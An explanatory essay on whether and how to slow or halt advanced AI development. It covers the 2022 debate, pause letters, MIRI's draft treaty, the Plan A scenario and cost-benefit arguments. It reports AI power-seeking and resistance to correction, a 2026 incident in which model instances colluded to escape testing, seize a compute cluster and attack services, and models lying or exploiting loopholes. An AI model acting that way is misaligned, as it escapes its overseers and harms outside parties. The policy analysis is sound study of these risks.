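# Whether to slow or halt the development of advanced AI, and how such efforts come to look like factional conflict

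## What slowing AI development means and how the dispute began

Many researchers who study artificial intelligence, including some who build it, believe that a sufficiently advanced system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. They disagree about what to do. For most of the field's history, they put nearly all their effort into making such systems safe, and few argued in public for building them more slowly or not at all. That changed in 2022, when a handful of forum and blog posts started a debate about slowing down. By the autumn of 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was calling for a slowdown.

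Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Alignment work tries to get systems to pursue what their makers or users intend, which making them more powerful does not guarantee. Both kinds of work require compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, need enormous amounts of it. "Containment" here means holding back the development of AGI, though other writing on AI often uses the word to mean locking a finished system in a secure environment.

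The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the core of the worry about control in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Suppose a company builds an agent, meaning a system that makes plans and acts on them to reach an objective, and training leaves it with an objective slightly different from the one its makers wanted. Money, computing power, influence and staying switched on all help with almost any objective. An agent capable enough to work this out would have an incentive to gather power and resist correction, even if it were neither conscious nor malicious. If it were also much more intelligent than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to stop it. Carlsmith broke his version of the argument into six premises, and a reader can reject any of them. However, cruder versions of the behaviour have since appeared in practice. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, an essay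 by Fist and Khan from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a case from July 2026 in which several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

### What counts as slowing down

The reason for wanting more time is that safety work may not keep up with AI capabilities. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful system it could build safely. The danger comes when the frontier moves outside the range. Safety research widens the range, risk evaluation shows the developer roughly where it ends, and what Carlsmith calls capability restraint is the willingness to stop there. He compares this to exploring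 a dark cave partly coated in toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight to find it, but neither helps much unless they stand still while the lamp works.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thought the companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

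People who argue about "slowing AI" often mean different things. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, distinguished three. AI progress could slow overall, as it would if funding fell. Effort could move away from work that leads more directly to dangerous systems, for instance if researchers and investors came to distrust very large models and put their time and money elsewhere. Or researchers could halt a whole category of work until they were highly confident it was safe. Such a halt might never end if the systems turned out to be inherently unsafe. Grace mentions a loose precedent in biology, where early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

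Stopping one kind of AI work is different from slowing the whole field. A law against training models above a certain size would halt one category of work, but if heavy investment continued in everything else, AI as a whole might advance almost as fast. A general fall in investment would probably slow safety research along with the rest. Fist and Khan propose moving people and compute out of the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and into applications and safety work if the danger becomes serious enough. They think innovation overall need not slow at all.

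Most ways of slowing AI development are mundane. Grace's list includes choosing a different career, persuading funders and hardware makers to stop helping, publishing fewer results that other laboratories could use, restricting chip supply, and agreeing in advance on precautions for well-defined situations. Almost anyone in the field could legally do at least one of these without waiting for a treaty.

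In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, sorts the options by who does the restraining. A company or country acting alone can "burn a lead", which means using its head start over rivals to work on safety without falling behind them. It can also drop out of the race and let others overtake it, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that causes the disaster, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. Neither option requires anyone else's consent. But a three-month lead gives a company only three months for safety work, and if it drops out, its rivals still pose the danger that made it leave.

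Restraint by many actors at once would also restrain rivals. Within a single country, the natural tool is regulation, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about it. Regulators already expect detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks it reasonable to ask at least as much of a company that might kill everyone. He finds the hard questions between countries, where no government can regulate and restraint would have to rely on treaties, export controls and inspectorates modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It helps that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, because anyone trying to limit development can apply pressure there.

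Carlsmith also separates slowing down from being able to slow down. A person might think it wrong to hold back AI today and still want governments and companies to "build the brakes" in case stronger evidence of danger arrives later. Several of the 2026 proposals are about the ability to slow down, and critics who treat them as demands for an immediate halt misread them.

### The posts of 2022

Some of these measures are so ordinary that it is strange how little people who feared extinction discussed them. Part of the explanation is how the field saw itself. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field's founders thought a small group of very clever people could solve the problem without outside help, and should do so quietly because public attention might set off a race towards superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's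 *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risk to a mass readership but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

In 2022 a writer with the username lc challenged this reticence on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. In a post titled "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", lc compared containment to delaying a hostile state's nuclear weapons programme, and asked why people with little hope for alignment research were not trying to talk AGI researchers out of their work. lc said the subject was "quasi-taboo". Some readers replied that they had been discussing it for years, while others immediately knew what lc meant.

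The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander opened "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (Astral Codex Ten, August 2022) by imagining a world where oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties. He wrote that AI already worked this way. The two biggest AI developers, DeepMind and OpenAI, also had two of the biggest safety teams. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers had left to start Anthropic and raised $580 million, most of it from people who shared their concern about safety. People who campaigned against these companies would be campaigning against their friends and, in some cases, their own investments.

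Alexander also thought there were good practical reasons to keep the peace. Public shaming would do the most damage to the companies capable of shame, and so give the lead to less careful firms or to China. It would also risk the safety teams' funding and access to new models, and the goodwill of the AI researchers from whom the safety field recruits. He called the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim". But he also said this was what readers of his AI safety posts asked about most often, so many of them were apparently not satisfied.

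Jeffrey Heninger's reply, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, added a reason more fundamental than tactics. Safety researchers and capabilities researchers both believed that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI was the best tool for building it. Oil companies and environmentalists do not share such a belief. To someone who believes in that utopia, the dispute is about how to build superintelligence safely, and a proposal not to build it sounds like giving up on the future.

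Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, after months of arguing the point in person. She agreed with lc about the quasi-taboo, while allowing that she had seen only her own corner of a large community. Some of the causes she suspected were less respectable than Alexander's. People who expected AI to bring very long lives did not want to die just before it arrived. People who admired technology found it painful to be, even superficially, on the side of the Luddites. Getting in the way of someone else's project felt hostile, as starting one's own did not, and the phrase "slow down AI" called up sabotage or terrorism, so that they dropped the thought as soon as they could. Grace also noticed a habit of rounding small things down to nothing: if a delay could not last for ever, people counted it as no delay at all. (She granted that this diagnosis might be unfair.)

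She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow some part of AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved a decent amount of thought. She was more bothered by a double standard. The same people who dismissed coordination as hopelessly ambitious had, she said, spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness.

### From the forums to the companies

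The argument reached the newspapers three months later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It quoted OpenAI's own remark that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of their compute, and said that point had come. If the companies would not agree to pause, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. No such pause followed, though Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune also noted that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it.

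On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no end date and would end only when scientists widely agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when there was "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of months, whatever anyone learned in that time. The 2025 statement fits Grace's description of a category of work halted until people can show it to be safe, but adds public consent as a second test. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters. The number of signatories later passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described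 them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

In 2026 the pressure began to come from inside the industry. The new concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic urged AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Critics consulted for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted the premise. More than 1,300 employees from every frontier AI company in the United States signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

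Then in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He used "pacing" to mean continued development at a limited rate, with time for safety work to keep up, and distinguished it from a halt. He still thought the 2023 letter had made little sense for its time, because the models of that day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps.

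### Three positions

By December 2026 the participants had roughly settled into three camps. The first wants to stop. The signatories of the 2025 statement want to stop the development of superintelligence, while the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, favour a global pause on frontier development, long enough for people to enhance human intelligence before they attempt alignment again. The second camp holds that slowing down is impossible or would do harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the AI race cannot slow, and calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. The third camp wants a managed slowdown, through rules that bind all the leading companies and, if possible, all the leading countries. Amodei is in this camp, as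 are Fist and Khan, though they attach more conditions. They want the government to prepare the means for a slowdown now and use them only if automated research proves as dangerous as its developers fear.

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers are locked in a race, so that anyone who slows down only lets someone less careful take the lead. People who think a slowdown is feasible still disagree about how much time it would buy and whether researchers could use that time well. Those who rate humanity's chances very low tend to think almost any plan is worth trying, while their critics answer that a bad plan can make low chances lower. Every campaign for restraint also asks particular people to give up work they believe in, so its organisers have to consider the worry Alexander raised in 2022, that AI researchers would come to see them as a hostile faction and stop listening.

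## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Most people who want a halt think nobody should build superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. They believe that nobody knows how yet and that making it safe will take a long time, but they don't oppose superintelligence in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the argument most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, but only for a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI.

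*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four of their colleagues at MIRI, makes a case that needs less certainty. Developers train a model with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can read the weights well enough to explain why the model made a particular choice or predict what it would do in a situation unlike its training, so nobody can edit them to give the model the goals they want. Companies have not even solved much easier problems. Users can still trick a model into giving answers that its developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could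 not recover from a failure.

Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, and they do not try to prove that alignment will fail. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who finds Yudkowsky and Soares wildly overconfident could still accept this argument, provided they also believe that a halt would not create dangers nearly as bad.

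Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so if they wait until the danger is clearer, they might find out only after they have gone too far. A halt would then be harder to arrange. Governments would have to control who ran the dangerous model as well as who trained new ones, which would take far more intrusive monitoring. Chips would also have spread further around the world, and if the model could do AI research, it might find ways to build its successors with fewer of them.

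Several AI companies hope to have early AGI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were much more careful than they are now. But a system capable enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous. They call relying on this approach "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

### Precedents for holding a technology back

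Grace argues that people slow down or turn away from valuable technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and the gene editing of embryos. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people worldwide a year. Technologies can also go unused for years when nobody is trying to hold them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A halt sounds extreme partly because many people think technological progress is inevitable, but Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

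The vaccine ban also shows that restraint can be a terrible mistake. But some of the cases are much better guides than others to whether people can hold back AI when they badly want it. Their relevance depends on how much people stood to gain, how many of them could have gone ahead, and whether anyone would have noticed.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, was at least as promising to biologists in the 1970s as large models were to AI researchers fifty years later. Many laboratories could do the work, and outsiders could not easily tell which ones were doing it. The biologists' moratorium held anyway, and their 1975 guidelines ruled out some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. But the biologists gave up very little, because they stopped only briefly and then resumed nearly everything they had wanted to do.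 Under a halt on frontier AI, companies would have to give up their main project, possibly for decades. The episode, known as Asilomar after the place where the biologists met, is good evidence that scientists can agree to leave certain experiments alone, but much weaker evidence that an industry would agree to stop.

Gene editing of embryos is closer to AI in one respect, because Grace thinks it could make whole countries more competitive. Hardly any country pursues it, though as far as she knows they never formally agreed not to. But the competitive gains would take a generation to arrive, since the children have to grow up first, whereas an AI company can sell a new model as soon as it is ready. Stigma and the threat of prison kept most scientists away from the work but did not stop everyone. A scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of babies, but the case came to light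 only after they were born.

Nuclear weapons are probably the closest precedent for a halt on AI. Many governments wanted them, few could make them, and the materials and factories are hard to hide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea joined, left and built its own. The world has lived with those four failures, but Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built outside a treaty could be as bad as a full nuclear war. By their own standard, a halt on AI has to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

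Anyone trying to enforce a halt could at least look for the large stocks of chips that frontier training needs. Research on better algorithms would be harder to find, since a small group can do it almost anywhere, as biologists could with recombinant DNA. MIRI's draft treaty has to deal with both the chips and the research.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China found a coalition and invite all other countries to join. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under the council would run the system day to day.

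The limits on training are set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Computing hardware is measured against NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| What someone wants to do | Rule in the draft | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
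| Train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned | A tenth of the limit for new models |
| Train with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Sixteen H100s reach 10²² in about a week |
| Train with less than 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted | Within reach of hobbyists and small laboratories |
| Own a connected cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility | About $500,000 of chips in 2025 |

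In the middle band, developers would hand over their code and data before they started, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Further training has a separate limit because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can try to prevent major upgrades. People could keep using existing AI services, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

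These limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They set it a little below the leading models of 2025, which they did not consider dangerous, to allow for algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Countries have previously agreed to limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships.

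Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in for danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, chose compute for their proposed "pause button" for much the same reason. Regulators can count operations before a model exists, while tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for. They also warn that any fixed limit goes out of date, and suggest lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. The figure they mention as typical in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP, is ten times MIRI's limit, and developers who crossed it would face closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

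The draft's most controversial part is its ban on some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they do not see how limits on compute could hold without it. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP, the largest allowed without approval, would match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs in a little over four years. Sudden advances would shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training for general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. For research in the prohibited category, the ban also covers funding, teaching and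 publishing.

Monitoring researchers would be awkward but might be possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they went next and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Tracking the chips is in some ways easier. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues would copy the separate arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the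 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would find existing chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use and informants. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is hard to hide, but clusters of fewer than about 100 are difficult to find. The draft gives governments 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared facility, yet under Scher and colleagues' own timetable, governments would still be registering the smallest ones in the second year.

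Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to check what the chips are being used for. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could limit cable speeds to let a data centre serve customers but not train new models. Secure monitoring built into the chips would probably take another two to five years to develop. Until then, the draft relies on cameras, power readings and people on site, and on switching the chips off where those measures aren't enough. If a country came under suspicion, the council could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

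Countries outside the coalition would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would begin with sanctions and visa bans, then could move to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Any member could act on credible evidence, but would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat was over. Before leaving the coalition, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

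### Pausing first and negotiating second

MIRI's treaty proposal sketches a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and secure communication channels, and agree to binding limits only after years of practice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would begin with a pause. On 1 December, the day after Amodei published his proposals, Lifland (2026) set out the group's position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to signal to China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume if, and only if, the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens. They should then go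 as slowly as they can without losing, while their government looks for ways to slow China down.

Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and Lifland thinks he believes the right choices at home could make the risk very small. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country cannot provide enough time. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also wants a deal but has less faith in goodwill. He argues that China will never accept permanent second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get an agreement.

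The weak point in this sequence is timing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, on and off for nine years. Negotiators might work much faster if they believed that everyone's survival was at stake, but Lifland's plan depends on their doing so, or on China also pausing during the talks. The plan does at least include a fallback. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause but criticises people who tell safety-minded companies to stop on their own without a plan for what happens if everyone else keeps going.

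The AI Futures Project's preferred agreement is its own Plan A, which it published in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In *AI 2040*, the project's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay its arrival until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, as wanting development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

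Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the old ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. They also make all AI research public. Companies may keep building better models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human minds and keep these systems in sealed data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the systems do. The systems spend years on alignment research, and no one may go further until people are very confident in the results.

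Plan A would allow supervised progress up to the threshold of superintelligence, then halt development. It differs from MIRI's draft in two important ways. MIRI would ban publishing the most dangerous research, whereas Plan A would publish everything, so that governments can see what companies are doing and no company gains by hiding a discovery. Plan A also relies on highly capable AIs to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reject that gamble, although Plan A would give the AIs more time and much better guards than any company would in a race. Alexander's main worry about a longer freeze is that the treaty would collapse before anyone had used the time. But the AI Futures Project does not rule one out, and Lifland names MIRI's treaty, under the label "Plan S", as an acceptable alternative to Plan A.

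### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

One objection to a halt is that someone will cheat. Supporters answer that cheating at the frontier takes a great deal of equipment. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while a data centre with 100,000 would need less than three hours, so the sites that matter most are also the easiest to find. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

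Because MIRI's limits are low, enforcement can also be imperfect for some time and still work. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and inspectors might well miss it. But if the limit is safely below the level of danger, the cluster's owners would have broken the treaty without building anything catastrophic.

That margin lasts only while algorithms stay roughly the same, and algorithms are the hardest thing to police. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore alternatives to current methods without anyone noticing. If one of those alternatives needed far less compute, inspectors could no longer learn much by counting chips. Plan A's openness would let governments see new methods sooner, but anyone running a secret project could read about them too.

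The draft's focus on training is also dated. Its authors chose it because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. Amodei wrote, in the essay Lifland was replying to, that models might soon be able to build their own successors without human help. If they could, inspectors would have to know what every large data centre was using its models for, and Scher and colleagues concede that such monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

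The agreement would also be hard to enforce against the United States or China. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, either country could block an inspection of its own territory, or a finding that it had used force without good reason. Under the draft, both countries would keep spying on each other and promise not to interfere with the other's spying. That might well expose a violation, but it would not stop one. As precedents for using force, Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, unlike China and the United States, so these cases don't show that either power could safely bomb the other's data centres if it broke the agreement. A halt between the two countries that matter most would last only as long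 as both governments believed that winning the race would be worse than stopping it.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for the treaty they proposed did not exist. By September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of an AI catastrophe had put the subject at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. Plan A is still a long shot in the view of the people who proposed it. A column by the company Timewell gives their estimate of its chances as between 3 and 15 per cent.

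## The case against slowing down

Some people would call a halt a mistake even if the United States and China agreed to it and kept the agreement, because people would go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and the governments enforcing the halt would gain powers they might never give up.

Opponents of slowing down disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some think it so unlikely that a delay would achieve almost nothing. Others put the risk at 10 or even 50 per cent but still expect a long delay, or the effort to impose one, to do more harm than good.

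### Opponents who think the risk is small

Matthew Barnett wants faster AI development for mostly ordinary reasons, such as better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider choice of goods. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he considers it very unlikely that AI will directly cause human extinction, and doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. Barnett thinks language models are improving in the same way and that a halt would interrupt this process. He sees no evidence that the models' good behaviour is an act.

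But people couldn't learn from a successful AI takeover as they do from a plane crash, because nobody would be in a position to investigate it. Barnett's argument therefore depends on milder failures teaching engineers enough before a fatal one occurs, and Scher and colleagues doubt that they will. Barnett was also writing six months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. That episode is compatible with his claim that models behave well in the vast majority of conversations, but people who worry about extinction have always been worried about the exceptions.

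In a comment on Barnett's post, the user titotal also objected that if society learns to live with a technology by using it, adapting should be easier when the technology changes gradually. This is a good objection to speeding AI up, but it doesn't support stopping it.

Both sides had made many of these arguments in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, held a debate on pausing AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Companies had taught models to refuse many harmful requests, which she took as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. She thought researchers needed advanced models to experiment on, because earlier attempts to rely on theory alone had led to dead ends. She also expected a pause to drive work into illegal laboratories and into countries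 that cared less about safety. Her critics replied that a model might give agreeable answers to the people who controlled it and still have quite different goals, and the two sides never settled the point. David Manheim, who had argued for regulation, concluded afterwards that the participants differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values.

### What a year of delay costs

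Amodei takes the risk seriously but rejects a halt. Lifland quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that this was impossible. MIRI, by contrast, wants developers to show that superintelligence is safe before they continue.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He hopes superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost. It might also help people prevent wars and defend themselves against engineered plagues.

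Some opponents of a halt expect it to greatly reduce economic growth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares stopping AI to halting technology itself, on the grounds that it would shut off the source of nearly all growth. One reader answered that even if the basic intelligence of AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still accelerate to comfortably above 5 per cent a year as people adapted existing AI to robotics and other uses. If so, a halt to frontier development would forgo the largest gains but still leave substantial ones, at least where people could keep using existing models, as MIRI's draft allows.

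Carlsmith's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives in expectation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. (Bostrom's daily figure implies a similar total of 62 million a year.) Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the people now alive, while extinction would kill all of them. The delay would therefore save lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.

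Strictly, the threshold is a little lower, because superintelligence can save lives only if it doesn't kill everyone. A year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than *m* × (1 − *p*), where *m* is the yearly death rate and *p* is the risk that remains after the delay. That threshold is 0.68 percentage points if the remaining risk is 9 per cent, and less than 0.4 if it is 50 per cent, so the more dangerous superintelligence looks, the less a year's delay has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

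The answer changes a lot if superintelligence would prevent only some of the deaths, or if future generations count. The last column below is for a risk that starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth of its remaining size each year.

| What safe superintelligence would do | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay | How long waiting would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death among people now alive | 0.75 points | About 4 years |
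| Prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points | About 25 years |
| Remove every other threat to humanity's future, with future generations counted | 0.1 points | About 22 years |

Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall, so these durations only illustrate how much the result depends on the assumptions. The first two durations are also somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But the calculation counts every death prevented as equal to a death from extinction. If AI gave each dying person only ten more years, while extinction took forty from the average person, the threshold in the first row would drop below 0.2 points.

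If future generations count, individual deaths matter much less than the chance of losing the whole future, and the danger of waiting is that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation before superintelligence could help to prevent it. Carlsmith puts such risks at about 0.1 per cent a year, rounding up an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. He thinks researchers could quite easily reduce the risk from AI by more than that each year, at least for some years. But he criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for near-proof of safety, however slowly the remaining risk was falling. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which weighs the same two kinds of danger, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

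Barnett does not think concern for future generations settles the matter. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that extinction would forfeit more than 10²³ future lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability was worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress. Barnett answers that this holds for an asteroid but not for AI, because AI systems that destroyed humanity could build a civilisation of their own. Eight billion people would have been killed, but intelligent life from Earth would still have a future. The value of that future depends on what the AI systems would do with it, and one of Barnett's readers expected a misaligned AI to do little that he would value.

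Barnett also objects, more generally, that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. That may be right, but the first row of the table does not depend on such a prediction. He would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and would refuse a ten-year delay to cut it by one. Both choices agree with the break-even calculation, although he says a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths, and at the present death rate it would be closer to 600 million. He opposes delay because he doubts that it would reduce the risk by anything like 0.75 points a year.

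### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom argues that developing AGI could be justified even if the risk is not small. He rejects the comparison of AGI to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will, and the patient has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

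He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, considering only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives them more expected years when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

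This figure depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years after launch. If life expectancy is 60 years instead, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent. The figure also compares building superintelligence with never building it, but few people are debating that choice, since even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

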